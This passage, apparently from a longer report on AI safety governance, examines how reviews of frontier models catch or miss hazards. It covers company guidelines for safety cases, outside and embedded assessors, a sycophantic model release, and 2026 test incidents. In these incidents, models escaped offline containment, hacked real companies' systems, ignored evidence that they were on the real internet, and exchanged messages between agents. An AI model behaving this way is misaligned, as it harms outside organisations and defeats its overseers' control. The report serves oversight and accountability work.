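The code helps explain why OpenAI's document for regulators covers harmful manipulation when the company's own framework doesn't track it. The processes in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* apply to covered models that the company has released, and to internal models only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. A hazard that arises during training could therefore need another kind of review.

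### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for such a review, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, on 28 September 2026, after AI agents had escaped from several test environments that summer. The guidelines call for structured safety documentation before the company continues any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards for its actions. OpenAI describes full safety cases as "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power.

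*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article by 卜 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a fuller account. The documentation must cover training that makes misaligned behaviour less likely, containment that keeps the model inside its test environment, and monitoring that catches known kinds of misbehaviour. Someone other than its authors then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and independently assessing the risk, and the training team must respond. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the documentation, and any one of them can veto the run.

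This gives both instructions to people in the same company. The authors argue that the run is safe, and the dissenter looks for reasons it might not be. The single veto also means a worried reviewer doesn't have to persuade a majority. However, the dissenter still works for OpenAI, and how much they find depends heavily on how much time they get. A dissenter who writes the report in an afternoon can hardly find as much as six outsiders found in three months.

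The guidelines also cover what happens after approval. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run if someone discovers a new problem that could invalidate the argument, such as a security flaw. DeepMind's reviewers had asked for such conditions because a sound argument may become unsound within months. OpenAI said it was putting the guidelines into practice and expected to revise them.

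### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic writes risk reports about its models and has asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, to review parts of them. Two reviews of the August 2026 report show how much the terms of a review can vary.

For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and they called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions. However, someone who has only the company's report can mainly check whether its reasoning is consistent, and would find it hard to identify a hazard that Anthropic's staff never wrote down.

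METR reviewed the section on AI that speeds up AI research, using the private report and extensive other data that Anthropic hadn't published. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of catastrophe from the models of mid-July was low. But METR thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, so the two organisations disagreed about how close the danger was.

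The public and private reports also left different impressions. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but found it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Although nothing in the public sentence was false, a reader who wanted to know whether a warning was due would have learned more from the private version, and only an outsider with access to both could point this out.

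Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from this review as well. METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted material.

### Assessors inside the companies

In October 2026, Anthropic went further and began giving a METR team employee-level access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help people who want to cause harm, so outsiders see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions instead. Сизов reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) that the team consists of six researchers with company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors.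 Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to the researchers as they would to colleagues.

OpenAI set out its own expectations in September. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that the company named four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, one of which gives it time to fix problems before publication. In November it chose Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first embedded assessors. The arrangements differ in what the assessors look for and what the public will learn:

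| Assessor | What it looks for | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Its own assessments. Anthropic can't veto them but can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Two reports. It can use what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. |
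| METR at OpenAI | Misaligned behaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing tests missed | Its findings, subject to redactions of confidential information and requests for delay |
| Transluce at OpenAI | How well the company's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | A report on released models only, with possible redactions |
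| Goodfire at OpenAI | Problems visible inside a model during training | Some findings, though OpenAI's researchers are the main audience |

Apollo's work shows how easily the same task can be framed differently. OpenAI's announcement, as reported in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists four claims for Apollo to assess, such as "Training did not incentivize subversion." Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the same work as four open questions, including whether training incentivizes subversion. The assessors may well run the same tests either way, but with OpenAI's wording they start from a reassuring statement to confirm or reject instead of an open question about what happened.

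METR's assignment at OpenAI is closer to "find how this is unsafe". METR sets its own priorities within the chosen run and searches for failures that the company's monitors may have missed. But it doesn't choose which run to examine, so a problem in a smaller run could go unnoticed.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is unusually open about the pilot's limits. Transluce's staff have six weeks from early December to study a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can read the models' raw reasoning and safety case documents, and they take no payment from OpenAI. They can ask for more access, and will report what they requested and what OpenAI refused. But they can't publish results about internal-only models, so if the most worrying behaviour occurs in one of those, the board's Safety and Security Committee will read about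 it in the unredacted report but the public won't be told.

Critics have mostly objected to the level of access. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many AI safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work for OpenAI. Such work may help the engineers who fix problems, but it gives outsiders less reason to treat Goodfire's findings as an independent check.

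Better access would not solve everything. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't yet make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can clearly confirm or refute. The reviewers of DeepMind's case ran into this problem when they had to supply their own definition of severe harm. An assessor working inside the company could more easily have asked what DeepMind meant, but someone at DeepMind would still have had to decide on a definition.

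By early December the new arrangements had only just begun at OpenAI, so it was too soon to say whether embedded assessors find hazards that employees miss.

### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

A sound safety case is of little use if the person who approves the release doesn't understand it. Writing a good one used to be a sign that people had understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this sign is no longer reliable, because companies make decisions under time pressure and AI can write documents that look coherent even if no one has thought them through.

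They propose two additional documents. An Understanding Basis explains why the available understanding is good enough for the decision. Its authors have to show, among other things, that the argument rests on facts, and they have to identify simplifications and check that they are true enough for the purpose. A Personal Understanding Statement sets out why the decision-maker understands the decision, the way the company has framed it, the system in its surroundings and the safety argument. The decision-maker has to show that they can explain each of these, reason about it, make predictions, challenge it and revise their view. They also record what they don't understand and whether it matters.

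At the online shop, a manager could sign a statement that they had read the refund agent's safety case. Under this proposal, a colleague might instead ask what would happen if a courier changed its email format, or what evidence would make the manager switch the agent off. A manager who couldn't answer would have found a gap in their knowledge, and possibly a new defeater.

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write its code, using DeepMind's scheming argument and the outside review as material. The work led them to change the decision, the system's design and the safety argument as they went along. They also wrote a test for the decision-maker, but nobody has taken it yet. The trial shows that people can write such questions, but not that executives would answer them honestly or that a company would delay a release because its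 chief executive had failed.

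## Checking what a review missed

One way to judge a review is to check its records after an incident to see whether anyone named the hazard and, if so, what happened next. But incidents give an incomplete picture. If reviewers find a hazard and engineers fix it, no incident follows, and a hazard that nobody has triggered yet hasn't caused one either.

People who know how something ended also tend to overestimate how easy it was to predict. A fair judgement of a review depends on what reviewers knew at the time, what they had to look for, and how often similar warnings had come to nothing.

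### OpenAI's sycophancy release

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then ran ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April, and on 2 May it described its review in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

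| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Safety tests | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, plus answers about subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the launch |
| Trial with a small number of users | Whether people preferred the new version | They seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model felt to use | Some said it "felt" slightly off |

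None of these checks measured whether the model agreed with people too readily. OpenAI's rules for its models already discouraged sycophancy, staff had discussed the risk for some time, and researchers at the company were studying emotional reliance. But nobody had turned any of this into a test that a model had to pass before launch.

The expert testers came closest to identifying sycophancy. Some worried about the model's tone and style, which were a symptom of it, but nobody explicitly named the hazard during the hands-on testing. A manager who hears that a model feels slightly off still doesn't know who could get hurt, or how.

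The trial with users was poorly suited to catching the problem. During training, OpenAI had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thinks this probably made the model more agreeable. Its trials count the same kind of rating, so a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well in them.

OpenAI had to decide whether good results outweighed the unease of a few experts. It launched the update and later called this "the wrong call". It promised to add sycophancy tests and to let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's impression and users seemed happy. It also planned an early trial for users who wanted to give direct feedback.

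Outsiders can't tell how strong the testers' warning in April was, or whether OpenAI should have acted on it, because OpenAI's account doesn't give the number of times testers were uneasy about an update that turned out well. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year. If testers had thought every one of them felt slightly off, the April warning would have meant little.

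### Models that reached real systems during tests

AI companies test how well their models can hack before releasing them. In a common exercise, the model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional company's computers. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google disclosed that models had reached real outside systems during such tests.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents, all in tests built by an outside partner, the security company Irregular. The prompts stated that the model had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test machines online. None of the prompts specified which systems the model could target.

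Anthropic's explanation changed within about six weeks. In July, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described the first three incidents as "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to a failure of the model's alignment. (A harness is the software that runs a model during a test.) By September, the company had concluded that the models were misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that they were on the real internet and had been willing to cause harm to finish a task. Anthropic said it had relied too heavily in July on what the models said they believed.

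A harmful action alone doesn't show that a model is misaligned. *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, a post on the Alignment Forum, argues that researchers who investigate worrying behaviour have mostly found innocent explanations. Anthropic began with a fairly innocent explanation, and further investigation counted against it. To separate the possible causes, the company reran parts of the tests with changes:

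| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 got clearer signs that it was on the real internet | It carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous |
| Claude Opus 4.7 got clues that nobody had authorised the attack | It went ahead significantly less often |
| Two newer models took a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test | They took severely harmful actions in 31% and 33% of runs, against 82% for Mythos 5 |

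The hazard came from combining a model inclined to press on with a test that gave it internet access and stated no limits. Some models behaved much worse than others in similar circumstances. However, Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the machines had been offline, and Opus 4.7 responded to information that the prompt could have included from the start. The percentages are probably higher than a fixed test would produce, because another AI was trying to provoke bad behaviour in those simulations.

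Other companies put more weight on the test set-up. Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026) reports that Google's model stopped after identifying the systems as belonging to real companies, and that Google didn't consider the behaviour misalignment. Meta blamed an error by its testing partner, according to Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026). In a post quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI similarly said that in one of its own cases the model had mistakenly treated a real website as part of the exercise. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the testing company Irregular accepts that its staff made a mistake and argues that the main incident reveals little about any particular model.

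The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* also places the fault in the supply chain for tests. That explains why several companies had the same trouble at once, but the models could also be faulty. Google and Meta may be right about their own models, but they would have a stronger case if they reran the tests with altered evidence, as Anthropic did.

The shared fault also makes incidents hard to count. CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted Meta's case as the third of its kind in recent weeks. Irregular says the later disclosures about its tests trace back to the issue Anthropic reported in July. Anyone who treated each announcement as a separate missed hazard would count one faulty set-up several times.

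### What the reviewers had been looking for

The hacking tests were themselves part of a safety review and were meant to measure what the model could do. Anthropic ran them without its usual safeguards against hacking because those safeguards would have hidden the model's abilities.

Other teams were checking for different things. Anthropic's security staff had worked since April to protect its models, its customers' data and its internal systems. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company acknowledged that this work had missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Its alignment auditors looked for bad behaviour, but had never tried a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. Irregular normally checked that the names of its fictional companies didn't belong to real ones, but in one case it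 overlooked a little-known website.

None of these assignments covered what would happen if a test machine were online. In *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*, Sabin (2026) cites a source who said that the AI companies and Irregular were not fully aligned on procedures and safeguards. Each side may have assumed that the other had checked the connection. Anthropic also admitted that a test can look low-risk because it contains only fictional companies.

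The published accounts don't show whether anyone raised the possibility beforehand. If nobody thought of it, a wider brief might have helped. Irregular usually has two or three days to complete a set of tests, so an engineer may instead have suggested another check and a manager may have decided there was no time. In that case, a wider brief wouldn't have helped, because the engineer needed more authority.

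Anthropic's training of Mythos 5 is better documented. The company made two versions and gave only one of them exercises that taught it to respect limits and accept failure. The version without these exercises did slightly worse on alignment tests, though the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it, and now thinks this was a mistake. As in the sycophancy release, a clear preference among people who had tried the model was given more weight than a weak warning.

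In its investigation, Anthropic also ran an AI monitor over transcripts of the incidents and compared what it found with different evidence. In the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of actions when it could read the model's reasoning, which described the environment as simulated, and about 50% when it could not. With an internal research model, the effect was the opposite: the monitor would probably have missed the incident if the model had not written that it had caused harm. A company could therefore give one reviewer a model's reasoning and another only its actions. The comparison covers just two incidents and an automated reviewer, so people might respond differently.

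Even a reviewer with the right question can miss a rare event. Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of its test transcripts. Its first search, in July, covered 141,006 runs and identified six in which a model had gained access to a real organisation's systems. If someone had read *n* of those runs at random, the chance of including at least one of the six would have been about:

1 − (1 − *n* / 141,006)⁶

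That gives 4% for 1,000 runs and 36% for 10,000.

### Warnings that did not stop a test

OpenAI's most serious case came in July 2026, when models in an internal hacking test got around the controls that kept them offline and reached systems at Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) finds causes in both the models and the test's set-up. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating. No OpenAI model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and the agents were especially persistent on those. The safeguards that protect ChatGPT's users were not running. In later tests, adding ChatGPT's usual software and instructions could make the model more than 100 times less likely to compromise the company's infrastructure.

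OpenAI staff had seen some warning signs before the Hugging Face breach. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and agents reaching the internet without permission. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on 27 June and that staff on call decided the test didn't need to stop. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage. The security team repaired the affected software and the tests resumed.

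The leaders of that response didn't know about the messages between agents or understand their significance. They fixed weaknesses in the software, but the models' behaviour also needed an explanation. Of the four stages at which a hazard can get lost, the main failure here was in passing it on.

OpenAI says these signals should have led to an earlier response, but adds that it has the benefit of hindsight. The staff on call had to interpret an alert during a test in which models were supposed to carry out attacks. Irregular describes a similar difficulty with its own logs, where most monitoring tools flag legitimate test activity as malicious. To judge the decision of 27 June fairly, an outsider would need to know how many similar alerts the staff had correctly dismissed.

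OpenAI has since set clearer rules for when to escalate a concern and who can stop or restart a run. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

### Estimating what nobody has found

A company can also estimate how many hazards remain without waiting for an incident. Ecologists count animals with a method called capture-recapture. They catch some fish in a lake, mark them and put them back. Later they make a second catch and count the marked fish in it. If half of the marked fish turn up again, the second catch probably contains about half of all the fish in the lake. Software engineers use the same reasoning to estimate how many faults remain after two people have inspected a document.

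Suppose two teams separately review the online shop's refund agent. One names 12 hazards and the other names 15, with 6 on both lists, which makes 21 distinct hazards. The second team found 6 of the first team's 12, so it seems to find about half of what is there. If its 15 hazards are half of the total, the total is 30:

estimated total = 12 × 15 / 6 = 30

Suppose one team lists 12 hazards and another lists 15, with 6 on both lists. Together they have found 21 distinct hazards, and the estimated total is 12 × 15 / 6 = 30, so an estimated 9 hazards were missed by both teams. If only 3 hazards were on both lists, the teams would have found 24 distinct hazards, but the estimated total would be 12 × 15 / 3 = 60, leaving an estimated 36 unfound.

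Estimates from such short lists are rough. A standard correction for small samples lowers the estimated totals from 30 to about 29 and from 60 to 51. With 6 shared hazards, the 95% range runs from the 21 already found to about 39. With 3, the upper end rises to about 84. The estimates also depend on which entries are counted as matches. If someone decided that one of the 6 shared entries was two different hazards, the overlap would fall to 5 and the uncorrected estimate would rise from 30 to 36.

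The method assumes that both teams examine the same version of the system, that they work separately, and that their entries are real hazards. It also assumes that the second team is as likely to find a hazard the first team found as one the first team missed.

### How framing distorts the estimate

Teams with different briefs break that last assumption. Suppose the refund agent really has 39 hazards, of which 15 concern privacy and 24 concern customers who don't get their money. A compliance team finds mostly the first kind, and a design team mostly the second:

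| Kind of hazard | Real total | Compliance team | Design team | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 15 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Lost refunds | 24 | 2 | 12 | 1 |
| All | 39 | 12 | 15 | 3 |

The formula again gives 60, although there are only 39 hazards. The overlap is small because the teams looked in different places, not because dozens of hazards are still hidden. Estimating each kind of hazard separately gives the right answers, 10 × 3 / 2 = 15 and 2 × 12 / 1 = 24, but only because the example was built that way. If the teams' findings had overlapped on one more refund hazard, the second estimate would have halved to 12.

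Two teams with the same checklist can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too low. If 10 of the 17 hazards they find are on both teams' lists, the estimated total is 18. The product may have few other hazards, or the teams may have found the same ones because they answered the same questions.

Neither estimate counts hazards that both teams were bound to miss. Suppose ten of the agent's hazards affect only people who need a refund to pay the rent, and nobody on either team has ever been in that position. If both teams miss those ten as a result, the estimates will be the same as if the hazards didn't exist.

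Anthropic's search for more incidents shows how this could happen. By August it knew of four. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found the same four, but no others as serious. Capture-recapture would give a total of 4 × 4 / 4 = 4, leaving none to find. The second search is reassuring about incidents like those four. But both searches relied on AI and looked for models that had reached the internet, so both could have missed other kinds of incidents.

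A sensible way to use the method would be to give each brief to two teams and calculate the overlap only between teams with the same brief. The company could then compare the lists across briefs to see which kinds of hazard each brings out. A high estimate of missed hazards would be a good reason to keep looking, but a low estimate alone wouldn't justify stopping.

### What to record

The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth. To judge its reviews, a company also needs a log that starts before anything has gone wrong, with an entry for each hazard. For the sycophancy release, an entry based on OpenAI's account might look like this:

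| Record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Concern, in the reviewer's words | The model "felt" slightly off |
| Source and brief | Expert testers, judging how the model feels to use |
| Stage | Hands-on testing before launch |
| What became of it | OpenAI launched the update because users in the trial liked it |
| What happened later | OpenAI began to withdraw the update within days |

A real entry would also include dates and the decision-maker's name. The company should lock the first four lines before launch, so that nobody can make a vague worry look more precise once they know what happened. It should keep the same records for launches that go well, and include concerns that managers rejected. Otherwise it can't tell how often testers' unease is followed by a problem.

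When two reviewers find the same hazard, the log should list both reviewers. If someone later merges the duplicate entries and keeps only the first reviewer's name, the record of the overlap is lost. The log should also include each reviewer's instructions and the version of the system they examined. Otherwise, nobody can tell later whether two lists differ because the instructions were different or because the system had changed.

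Staff may write less in a hazard log if they expect lawyers to read it. Axios reports that Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in August 2026 over the Hugging Face incident, and that other states asked the company to preserve internal documents. A company can't promise its employees that a log will stay private, but it can promise not to punish someone for recording a hazard that a manager later decided to leave unfixed.
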